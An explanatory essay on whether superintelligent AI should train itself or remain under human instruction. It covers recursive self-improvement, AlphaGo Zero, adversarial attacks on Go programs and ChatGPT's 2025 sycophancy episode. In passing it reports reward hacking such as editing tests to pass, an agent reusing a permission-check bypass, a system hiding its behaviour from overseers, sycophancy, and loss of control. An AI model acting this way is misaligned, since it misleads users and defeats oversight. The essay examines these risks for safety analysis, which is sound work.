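# Whether a superintelligent AI should be allowed to keep teaching itself or be restricted to human instruction

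## The question, and the places people can hold in AI training

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from training material that people or the systems themselves provide. In human instruction, people supply or approve the examples, exercises, grades and changes, while in self-teaching the AI system produces its own. Developers now mix the two, and the self-taught part is growing. Jared Kaplan, chief scientist of the AI company Anthropic, told The Guardian in an interview of December 2, 2025 that humanity will have to decide by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027, whether to let AI systems train themselves to become more powerful. Magzter's *Ultimate Risk: AI Pioneer Warns of Danger of Humans Losing Control* reproduces the interview. Kaplan called this step the "ultimate risk". It could start a beneficial "intelligence explosion", in which AI ability grows faster and faster, or it could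 be the moment people lose control.

The question is hardest for a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best human thinkers in nearly all fields. People can check the work of a system that knows less than they do, but their checks become less reliable once it knows more. Mistakes in training such a system also do more harm.

Kaplan's wording suggests a single switch. Training has several steps, though, and people can leave one of them while keeping another.

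### How a model learns

An AI model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. To train a language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a program first feeds it a stretch of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the program shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the real next word more probable. The program repeats this over an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people. Developers then usually train the model on a smaller set of example answers, so that it learns to respond to a request instead of continuing it.

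Imitation of this sort requires somebody to have produced a good example first, whereas reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and the program adjusts the parameters to make behaviour with a higher reward more likely. For example, a model might write ten versions of a function that sorts a list, of which two pass a set of tests. The program then adjusts the parameters to make the behaviour that produced those two more likely. Nobody needs to know how to write the function, as long as the tests can identify a version that works.

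A person can give the grades in reinforcement learning (RL), but people are slow and RL needs a great many grades. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second model to predict those choices. The second model's predictions then serve as the reward. An automatic check, such as a test suite or the rules of a game, gives the grade without a human judge. In self-play, a system improves by playing against copies of itself, so its opponent gets stronger as it does.

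Whatever its source, the reward is a number that stands in for something people want. A model can earn a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, for example by editing tests so that they always pass. This is called reward hacking. The wider concern is alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend and value.

### Five places for a person

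If people leave every step of this process, the result is full recursive self-improvement (RSI). In RSI, an AI system builds a better successor, which then builds a better one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines the full version as a system that designs and develops its successor entirely on its own, and adds that no such system exists yet. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of law and computer science, compares the process to a family line in which people ask an AI for a better "child", then ask the child for a child of its own.

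The word "self" can mislead here. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the process can involve a research organisation of AI agents, people, automated graders and computers, not just one program rewriting its own code. Anyone who describes such a process therefore has to specify how much people do in it, and where. Five places cover most of the possibilities.

People can choose the training data, such as the books, websites and worked answers a model learns from. A model can take over this job by filtering text or writing new text for its successor. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, think it plausible that this is already happening, as models that reason at length produce better training material for the next generation. People may not be able to check such material just by reading it. Gong, Bi and colleagues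 (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, cite research on "subliminal learning", in which a trait passed from one model to another through generated data that did not openly express it.

People can also set the exercises, which in RL are the coding problems, proofs or games the model practises on. Whoever sets them largely determines what the model becomes good at. A model that sets its own exercises can keep them at the edge of its ability, and the supply is not limited by how many problems people have time to write.

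Much of the dispute is about how an AI's answers are graded. A person can mark every answer, write the marking scheme and leave the marking to a program, or do neither. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that the reliability of grading was the bottleneck in every branch of the field. Self-training works in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, and works less well where no such check exists. They rank graders from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom, and observe that the self-improvement demonstrated so far gets weaker down the ranking. Because 74% of the papers date from 2026 and one person did the sorting, the survey is better evidence of what researchers are working on than of which results will last. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge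 that even a proof checker cannot decide which theorems are worth proving.

People can also hold a place in the code and method of training. These include the program that updates the parameters, the architecture (the layout of the model's calculations) and the order of the different kinds of training. A person can write a change to any of these, approve one that an AI system wrote, or learn of one after it is made.

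The fifth place people can hold is deciding whether to train the next model and whether to use it. This takes few hours of human work, so people can keep it even if machines do everything else. But someone who holds only this place has to judge the new model by tests and reports from the other four.

| Place | Full human instruction | Current practice (2026) | Full RSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the data | People write or select all of it | People select it; models generate a growing part | The AI system generates and selects it |
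| Setting the exercises | People write every task | People and models both write tasks | The AI system sets its own |
| Giving the grades | People judge every answer | Programs and trained graders score; people audit | The AI system grades, and may redefine "better" |
| Changing the code or method | People write every change | AI writes much of the code; people choose most directions | The AI system makes and approves changes |
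| Deciding on the next model | People decide | People decide | The AI system decides |

The "current practice" column is approximate because practice varies between developers and tasks. For grades, it follows Chen and colleagues, who describe nearly all the work in their survey as "human-on-the-loop", meaning that a program produces the grade while people audit the outcome and control release. They use "human in the loop" only when a person reviews each change, and "closed loop" only when nobody does.

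Anthropic reports that its AI, Claude, already writes most of the company's code, while its staff still choose the problems and judge which results to trust. *ZGCM-1* (2026), an account of building an open model for mathematics and search, includes its team's ratings of AI autonomy in each part of the work, on a scale from 1 to 5. Running experiments and deploying the model reached level 4, at which AI plans and carries out work within objectives that people set. People kept more control over the design of the architecture and the learning algorithm. That work was rated level 2, at which people specify the procedure, and never rose above level 3.

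For the last row, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* relays the company's statement that its people still set priorities, assess results and decide whether to develop or deploy a system. OpenAI intends the rest of the division of labor to change, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) names an automated AI researcher as the goal. Most of this evidence is developers' descriptions of themselves. Chen and colleagues warn that outsiders can see only what the leading companies publish, and that the most advanced work is the least visible.

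### From Good's machine to "seed AI"

The argument behind full RSI dates to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good imagined a machine that surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

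Good attached a condition to that sentence, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote the sentence sometimes leave the condition out. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, for example, ends the quotation just before it. Good was relying on the machine to tell us how to control it, which only helps if the way it was made has already left it willing to answer truthfully, so who trained it, and on what, matters before the explosion begins.

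The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition of a superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not single intellects, though they can do things no individual can. Genewein and colleagues set a higher threshold, a system more capable than large organisations of people. The difference matters for human instruction because the people who supervise a model's training work as an organisation, with tools and other models to help them. Together they might still be able to check a system that outthinks any one of them, but they could not check one that outthinks the whole organisation, or at least not by the same means.

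The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the name "seed AI" to a system designed from the start to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) called human culture "weakly" self-improving, because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to get but the brains doing the work stay much the same. A seed AI would be "strongly" self-improving, because its gains would raise the intelligence that produces the next gains. He did not expect this to start quickly. A young system would have to work on small parts of itself, using simple measures of improvement supplied by its programmers, and for a long time the programmers would drive nearly all the progress, even where the AI had taken over a good share of the work. Developers described a similar division of labour in 2026. Yudkowsky also thought that a strongly self-improving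 process might grow more slowly than an exponential at first and faster than one later, so a slow start would be weak evidence of the later pace.

### Improving once, keeping the change, changing the changer

People use "self-improvement" for processes with very different risks. Gong and colleagues distinguish three kinds. In local improvement, a system improves its work within one episode and keeps nothing afterward. For example, a chatbot rereads its draft, fixes an error, and starts the next conversation unchanged. In persistent adaptation, the system keeps the change, either in the model's parameters or in a stored memory, skill or tool. In recursive development, the system changes the procedures that produce, judge or accept its later changes.

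Their notation makes the boundaries fairly exact. S is the lasting state of the system. An updater U proposes changes to S, an evaluator J guides the choice among them, and the system commits the chosen change, producing a new S. Local improvement leaves S unchanged. Persistent adaptation changes S while U and J stay fixed. Recursive development also changes U or J.

Gong and colleagues illustrate the first boundary with two coding agents that happen to find a way around a permission check. One uses the trick once and retains nothing. The other stores it as a reusable skill, gets a high score for the finished task, and uses the trick again. A model that later trains on this agent's work may learn to do the same. To extend the example, suppose the agent could also revise the evaluator and used its own high-scoring work as the standard. The evaluator would then score the trick as good practice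 instead of flagging it.

Even self-criticism, the mildest kind of self-teaching, relies on outside feedback. Chen and colleagues cite an influential finding that language models largely could not correct their own reasoning without external feedback, and that trying could make their answers worse. Most newer systems in their survey therefore tie self-criticism to an external check, such as running the code.

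Persistent adaptation and recursive development are harder to tell apart in practice. An agent that rewrites its own software has kept a change, but whether it has also changed how later changes come about depends on which part it rewrote. A better test score does not settle that. The three kinds also do not correspond to levels of intelligence, because the third requires a system to have access to its own evaluator, which a weak system may have and a very strong one may lack.

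### What people add, and what they cost

The first argument for self-teaching is that people have written a finite amount of good text, and on some subjects a superintelligence would be learning things nobody has written down. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past a shortage of data fairly smoothly by training on data that systems generate as they act in simulations and in the real world.

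Speed is the other part of the case. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process that does not speed up limits the speed of the whole. If human checking takes a tenth of the time and stays at its old pace, the whole can never run more than ten times faster, however fast the machines do the rest. Anthropic has already met this limit in a small way, since human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the code. Removing people would lift this particular limit. If better AI then speeds up the research that makes AI better, the rate of growth could itself keep rising, though Genewein and colleagues expect that some kind of friction would eventually make growth level off, and say that nobody knows at what point.

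Speed could also help safety. Fortune (2026) reports the hope that recursive self-improvement (RSI) will produce a breakthrough in alignment, with AI systems finding methods that people have not. It also reports that many safety researchers fear other abilities will advance faster than alignment.

In return, people offer a chance to notice a mistake while they can still undo it. Gong and colleagues describe how errors build up when later updates rest on earlier ones. For example, a system writes an inaccurate summary, turns it into a skill, and takes the skill's apparent success as confirmation. Deleting the summary then does not remove what the system has built on it. Anthropic raises the same possibility across generations of models. The occasional misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood until people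 lose control. Anthropic also offers the opposite forecast, that well-aligned models would solve the problem or be wise enough to stop. Zittrain doubts that people would turn back even if they could, because the benefits of cheap superintelligence would be so hard to give up.

Human instruction has faults too. People reward answers that please them, as became clear in 2025 when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, and a reviewer with a thousand changes to approve may stop reading them. Keeping a person at every step is therefore not obviously safer than keeping people at a few steps where they can pay attention. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), which presents a system for improving self-improving systems, favours keeping people at a few steps for a first deployment in an unfamiliar field. Three of the system's components do bulk work, such as synthesising thousands of records, which a person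 would only slow down. Four others make a few decisions that need judgement, and a person could take over the one that schedules the work while the bulk work runs automatically. The paper treats this arrangement as a stage on the way to full autonomy. Whether that stage should end depends on how much the person can find out about what the automatic parts are doing, because nobody can act on an error that builds up there until it shows in the reports.

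## AlphaGo Zero: learning Go without human games

The best historical evidence for self-teaching comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. There are far too many possible games for a computer to search them all, and for decades programs played at amateur level. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned from the games of human experts. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, started in 2017 with the rules, random moves and no human games. After three days of playing itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

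Google DeepMind (2017) gave a practical reason for training AI without human knowledge, which can be costly, unreliable or unavailable for some problems. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues add in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the *Nature* paper on AlphaGo Zero, that even reliable human data may limit the performance of a system that learns by copying it.

The AlphaGo that played Lee used two neural networks, the type of adjustable function behind most modern AI. A "policy network" gave a probability to each possible move, and a "value network" estimated who would win. DeepMind trained the policy network to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it by reinforcement learning (RL). The value network learned from games that the program played against itself, so AlphaGo already relied heavily on self-play in 2016. AlphaGo Zero dropped both the training on human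 experts' moves and the "handcrafted features", the aspects of a position that programmers had picked out for the network.

### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. Given a position *s*, the network outputs *p*, a list of probabilities for the possible moves, and *v*, an estimate of the result for the player to move, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). The network's parameters are random before training, so both outputs are useless at first.

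Before each move, the program runs a search, trying out continuations on an internal board, instead of simply playing the move that the network rates highest. It runs 1,600 simulations per move, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts from the current position and at every step takes the move with the highest total of two numbers. The first is the average value of the positions found beyond that move so far. The second is a bonus that is large for moves to which the network gives a high probability and shrinks each time the search tries the move. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the averages along the path that led there.

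By the end, the search has visited the promising moves most often, and each move's share of the visits gives a second list of probabilities, *π*, which is usually much better than the network's own. For example, the network may give a high probability to a move that captures some stones. If the search reaches positions where the opponent recaptures two moves later, it visits that move less and other moves more.

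The program picks its move from *π*, does the same for the other side, and continues until the game ends. A scoring rule then gives the result, *z*, which is +1 for positions where the player to move went on to win and −1 where that player lost. Each position, with its *π* and *z*, becomes a training example. Training adjusts the network's parameters, *θ*, to reduce a number called the loss:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − *π*ᵀ log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

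The term (*z* − *v*)² is the squared error in the predicted result. If the network gave *v* = 0.2 and the player then lost, it equals (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. The term −*π*ᵀ log *p* is lowest when the network's move probabilities match the search's. It is the sum, over all moves, of the search's probability times the natural logarithm of the network's probability, with the sign changed. If a position has only two moves, to which the network gave 10% and 90% and the search gave 60% and 40%, this term equals 1.42. It would fall to 0.67 if the network matched the search. The last term, *c*‖*θ*‖², is a small penalty on large parameters (*c* is 0.0001), which makes the network less likely to memorise quirks of particular games.

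The adjusted network guides the next round of searches, which find better moves and give the network a better target. In principle, this loop could just reinforce the network's existing evaluations. The result *z* guards against that because the rules of Go determine it, regardless of what the network predicted.

People wrote the test for choosing which version of the network generated the training games, but the program applied it without anyone approving each change. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them.

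### What the match scores show

The three-day run produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero overtook the 2016 program, AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months. The 100–0 match used the same two-hour time limits as the match in Seoul. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four of Google's AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. A longer run, with a network twice as deep, took 40 days and 29 million games. Silver and colleagues rated the programs on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of the time.

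| Version | Start of training | Result against people | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Human expert games | Beat Fan Hui, the European champion | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Human expert games | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Human expert games, then AlphaGo Zero's learning method | Beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017, 40-day run) | Random play | Played only other programs | 5,185 |

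The score of 100–0 exaggerates what self-teaching alone achieved, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver and colleagues tested the design separately by training four networks on the same set of games. A newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added around 600 more. The gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero after 40 days of training is 1,446 points. The two measurements are not strictly comparable, but network design clearly accounts for a lot of the gap.

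Two other comparisons are more informative. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design only to imitate human games from an online Go server. This network was stronger than AlphaGo Zero at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero and differed mainly in starting from human games and using handcrafted features. AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. Human knowledge gave no lasting advantage in Go and may have been a handicap, although Master, which started from human games, was still far stronger than any human player.

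AlphaGo Zero learned some of what human players know, but in a different order. It rediscovered standard professional corner sequences, then came to prefer variations that were previously unknown. Beginners learn "ladders", long chains of forced captures, early on, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. A person testing it partway through could have badly misjudged its strength from its weakness at ladders.

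Later that year, DeepMind's *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a general version of the method that used one algorithm for Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), with no knowledge of each game beyond its rules. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in all three games, while the best chess programs of the time depended on years of tuning by people who knew chess. A later program, MuZero, was not given the rules either and learned to predict the effects of its moves from experience, though it still received the result of each game.

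### The ceiling is in the grading

People had no role in two of the five places in AlphaGo Zero's training. The system generated its own data, and it set its own exercises, since its opponent was always a copy of itself. People still supplied the code and method, including the network's design, which they took from research on image recognition. They also controlled the grades, in that they wrote the rule that assigned them.

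Even in Go, people had to define winning in a way that a program could compute. Human players end a game by agreeing on who controls what, and Silver and colleagues note that human scoring is not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries. They therefore trained AlphaGo Zero under Tromp-Taylor scoring, a formal version of the rules that a program can apply to any position, and used Chinese rules for the matches.

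Move 37 in the second game, the most famous move of AlphaGo's match with Lee, is often cited as a reason to take people out of training. Jeremy Kahn, the AI editor of Fortune, recounts in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (2026) that expert commentators took the move for a mistake before it proved to be a key to the win. Human graders might have marked it down, and training would then have made such moves rarer. But the program that played it had learned from human games, so the move is evidence against having people grade moves and only weak evidence against having them supply games to learn from. AlphaGo Master is also evidence that a system can start from human knowledge and go well past it, as long as something other than human opinion determines what counts as better.

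### Beating KataGo with bad Go

Self-play left a weakness that took years to find. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, which learned mainly by self-play in the manner of AlphaGo Zero. They trained programs called "adversaries" solely to beat it. The adversaries won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings by tricking it into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. Human experts could learn the method and consistently beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

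The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, so the fault is probably not unique to KataGo. Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness survived even in versions of KataGo that had practised against the attack.

A program that practises only against itself mostly encounters positions that its own style of play produces. Its estimates become very accurate for those positions but remain untested for others. If both copies misjudge a group of stones as safe, neither attacks it, so no game produces the result that would correct the error. AlphaGo Zero's designers added random noise to the search so that it might try any move, but a tactic that requires a long series of unusual moves is still very unlikely to arise by chance. The promotion test would not reveal the error either, because the new and old versions share it.

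Beating the previous version can also be a poor measure of progress. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock loses to one who always chooses paper, who loses to one who always chooses scissors, who loses to the first player. Each new player wins every game against the one before it, but none is better overall than the first. Go mostly doesn't have such cycles, as the rise in ratings shows, but parts of a game can.

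KataGo's training games were all scored correctly, and its weakness came from which games it played. Any proposal to rely on automatic checks has the same limit, because even a perfect check helps only with the cases it is applied to. More human examples would probably not have fixed the weakness, since experts seldom play bad Go on purpose. A group of outsiders found it by searching for flaws with their own program. People can do this kind of testing without being better than the system they are testing, though the failed repair suggests that finding a fault may be easier than removing it.

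### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, a lead author of the AlphaGo Zero paper, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI in general should learn as these programs did. They expect a shortage of human data to hold back any system that only imitates people, and they add that the data contains human mistakes. An AI trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and imitating those experts more closely would never have corrected it. People corrected such ideas by experiment, and Silver and Sutton want AI systems to do the same, in "streams" of experience that last for years instead of short conversations.

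Their main example is AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more with the help of a proof-checking program. Because it started from human proofs, AlphaProof, like AlphaGo Master, is evidence that a system can go beyond human data, but not that it can do without it. Later language models such as Absolute Zero went further and generated their own exercises.

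Silver and Sutton object to "prejudgement", in which an expert decides whether an action is good before anyone has seen its consequences. They want "grounded" rewards, which measure those consequences in the world. An expert who approves a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging, whereas a person who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty is giving a grounded reward, even though the judgement is human. People therefore remain part of the world that the system learns from. Other grounded signals include exam results, heart rate and the measured strength of a new material.

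A system that pursued only one of these signals would be a poor assistant, so the essay sketches a two-level reward. A user states a goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network turns it into a combination of measurements, such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The system learns by itself to improve those measurements, while the user's reported satisfaction is used to adjust the combination. A small amount of human input could then steer a large amount of self-teaching. In terms of the five places, people would stop grading individual answers but keep some control over what the grade measures.

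Silver and Sutton accept that this would increase some risks. Systems that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and systems that stop reasoning in human ways may be harder to understand. But they also see three benefits for safety:

- A system that keeps learning can adapt when the world changes, for example when hardware breaks or a pandemic begins, and can notice that its behaviour is upsetting people and change it.
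- People can correct a bad reward step by step. The essay takes up Bostrom's thought experiment of an AI that turns the whole Earth into paperclips, and argues that signs of human concern could change the reward well before that point.
- Experience in the physical world takes time. A new drug needs trials however clever its designer is, and this may act as a brake on AI self-improvement.

The last benefit is weakest for recursive self-improvement (RSI), the case that matters most here, because RSI consists largely of writing and testing software, and many of those experiments need no laboratory or patients. Large training runs take weeks or months, but that delay shrinks as computers and methods improve. The benefit is also in tension with the case for self-teaching, since much of the appeal of self-teaching is its speed. AlphaGo Zero's longer run, for example, averaged about eight complete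 games per second for 40 days.

Correcting the reward step by step depends on people noticing the problem in time and on the system not interfering. A system that learns from signs of human concern can reduce those signs by behaving better or by hiding what it does, and people cannot tell which from the signs alone. Silver and Sutton themselves say that perfect alignment is not guaranteed.

### A company built on the idea

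Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to lead Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build a superintelligence by reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed round (a company's first major investment) ever in Europe. Four of the six people who joined as "cofounders" had been Silver's colleagues at DeepMind. The state-owned British Business Bank invested $20 million, and DSIT's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* (2026) announced a further investment from the British government's Sovereign AI Fund.

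Ineffable Intelligence describes its goal as a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience, from basic movement to scientific breakthroughs. Google Cloud and Ineffable Intelligence's *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission* (2026), a press release about the computers the company will use, describes a superlearner that would work without human data and would rediscover language, science and mathematics before going beyond them. This goes further than the essay, which allowed for human data and for users who steer the reward. Doing without human data is also a gamble, and the results from AlphaGo Master and AlphaProof do not show that it is necessary, since both systems started from human work and surpassed most or all people. The press release gives no results yet and does not explain the superlearner's reward, which somebody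 at the company will have to choose.

### Whether Go is a good model for the world

Soon after Silver and Sutton's essay appeared, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably consist of reinforcement learning agents that have more in common with MuZero than with today's language models. He disagrees with Silver and Sutton about whether anyone knows how to make such agents obey people or care about their welfare. He reads the essay as treating this problem as already solvable in outline. That reading is slightly unfair, since Silver and Sutton offer their two-level reward as a sketch that "may" work and call for more research. Still, the essay does not show that a system trained this way would end up pursuing what its users want.

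In a follow-up, *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes expects old alignment failures to return with reinforcement learning, because programmers write its reward functions in code, not in ordinary language. A language model is trained on a great deal of writing about what people mean by "get fitter", but a system that learns from nothing has only the formula. If the formula rewards a low resting heart rate, the system could earn its reward by recommending exercise, but also by recommending beta blockers, a common heart medicine that lowers heart rate, to healthy people. This is called reward hacking, and it has also occurred in the training of commercial language models.

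Byrnes also raises "goal misgeneralization", in which a system learns a goal that fits the reward during training but differs from it elsewhere. KataGo failed similarly, playing excellently in familiar positions and badly in strange ones. But KataGo's fault was in its skill, so it lost a game. A system with this kind of fault in its goals could stay highly competent while pursuing the wrong thing.

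Go avoids most of these difficulties. A program can work out who has won, and no sequence of moves can alter the scoring rule. Winning by that rule is the same as really winning, because the game consists of its rules. Human welfare has no such rule. Heart rate, income and reported happiness each track part of it, people disagree about how to weigh the parts, and a capable system could alter the measurements or influence the people who report them. Silver and Sutton recognise much of this gap. They write that the game-playing systems never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones, and they hope that richer signals and user feedback will now make this possible.

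Mistakes in Go also harmed no one. AlphaGo Zero could begin with random moves and lose millions of games to itself, whereas an assistant that gave random medical advice to its first few million patients would be intolerable. Silver and colleagues say their approach applies most directly to two-player games in which both players can see everything and one side's gain is the other's loss.

Some valuable work, such as proving theorems, resembles Go. A proof checker can reliably show whether a proof is valid, a failed proof harms nobody, and a system can make millions of attempts. There is a strong case for letting AI teach itself such work, even well beyond human ability, provided people also test it on problems it would not have chosen. In medicine, politics or the design of a successor AI, the reward must at some point come from people's judgement of whether things are going well. Silver and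 Sutton's scheme relies on the user's satisfaction for that judgement at its top level, but users are sometimes satisfied with things that are bad for them.

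## ChatGPT's flattering update: what goes wrong when people are the teachers

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI started to withdraw it three days later. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and their ratings of its answers had probably contributed to the problem.

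Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, or agreeing with or pleasing users at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. The way reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works explains how a fairly mild human preference can have such a large effect.

### From a choice to a reward

The second model in RLHF, which learns to predict people's choices, is called the reward model. It gives each answer a number, *r*, and developers assume that these numbers predict the choice between two answers, A and B, in this way:

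*P*(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*))

The sigmoid function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every reward would not change the probabilities.

Suppose a user asks for help with a school talk claiming, falsely, that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Answer A goes along with the claim and answer B corrects it. Out of 100 people, 60 prefer A, perhaps because it is friendlier. If the reward model starts with *r*(A) = 0.5 and *r*(B) = 1.5, it predicts that only 27% of people will choose A. The fitting program raises *r*(A) and lowers *r*(B) until the prediction is 60%, which happens when *r*(A) exceeds *r*(B) by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The reward model now accurately predicts what people prefer, and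 it gives the false answer a higher reward.

The language model then trains against these rewards. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal of this step as:

maximise E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is an answer, π is the model in training and π_base is the model it started from. The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty based on the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The penalty keeps the model near its starting point, where its answers still resemble the ones people compared. A larger β weakens the penalty, so training pushes harder toward high rewards. In the ideal case, the result is:

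π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_base(*y* | *x*) · e^(β*r*(*x*, *y*))

In words, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose the starting model goes along with the mistake about the Great Wall 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time. With β = 1, the agreeable answer rises to 39%. With β = 5, it rises to 76%, even though only 60% of the raters preferred it.

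Shapira and colleagues prove this more generally. Training increases sycophancy when agreeable answers are overrepresented among the starting model's high-reward answers, and decreases it when corrections are. To measure how often each case occurs, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they picked the highest-scoring of several replies, having more replies to choose from increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. Human feedback therefore favoured the truth in most cases, but it favoured agreeing with the user's mistake often enough to be a serious problem.

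A simple remedy, in theory, is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. This requires a reliable detector of agreement and someone who knows which beliefs are false. Identifying false beliefs is easy for claims about the Great Wall but would be much harder for questions that only a superintelligence can answer.

### What OpenAI's tests missed

OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail a few days later. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also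 changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. OpenAI made this diagnosis after the fact, so we can't tell from the episode how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But the explanation fits the theory well. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters are most biased toward agreement when they also wrote the prompt, as ChatGPT's users did, because a person who holds a mistaken belief is then grading the answer that corrects it.

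The update passed OpenAI's standard evaluations and did well in an A/B test, in which the company gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. None of the evaluations OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The A/B test was unlikely to expose the sycophancy because it relied partly on the same kind of approval the model had just trained on. AlphaGo Zero's promotion test had a similar weakness.

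Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, though nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good test results. It released the update, and later said this was the wrong decision.

People held two places in this process, giving grades and deciding on release, and they did badly in both. But the testers were people too. They had spent a long time with the model and compared it with a written idea of good behaviour, while a user pressing a button was reacting to one answer. OpenAI's changes mostly shift influence from quick reactions to considered ones. The company said it would:

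- treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as grounds for blocking a release, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good;
- add tests for sycophancy to its release process;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first;
- announce even small updates, with their known limitations.

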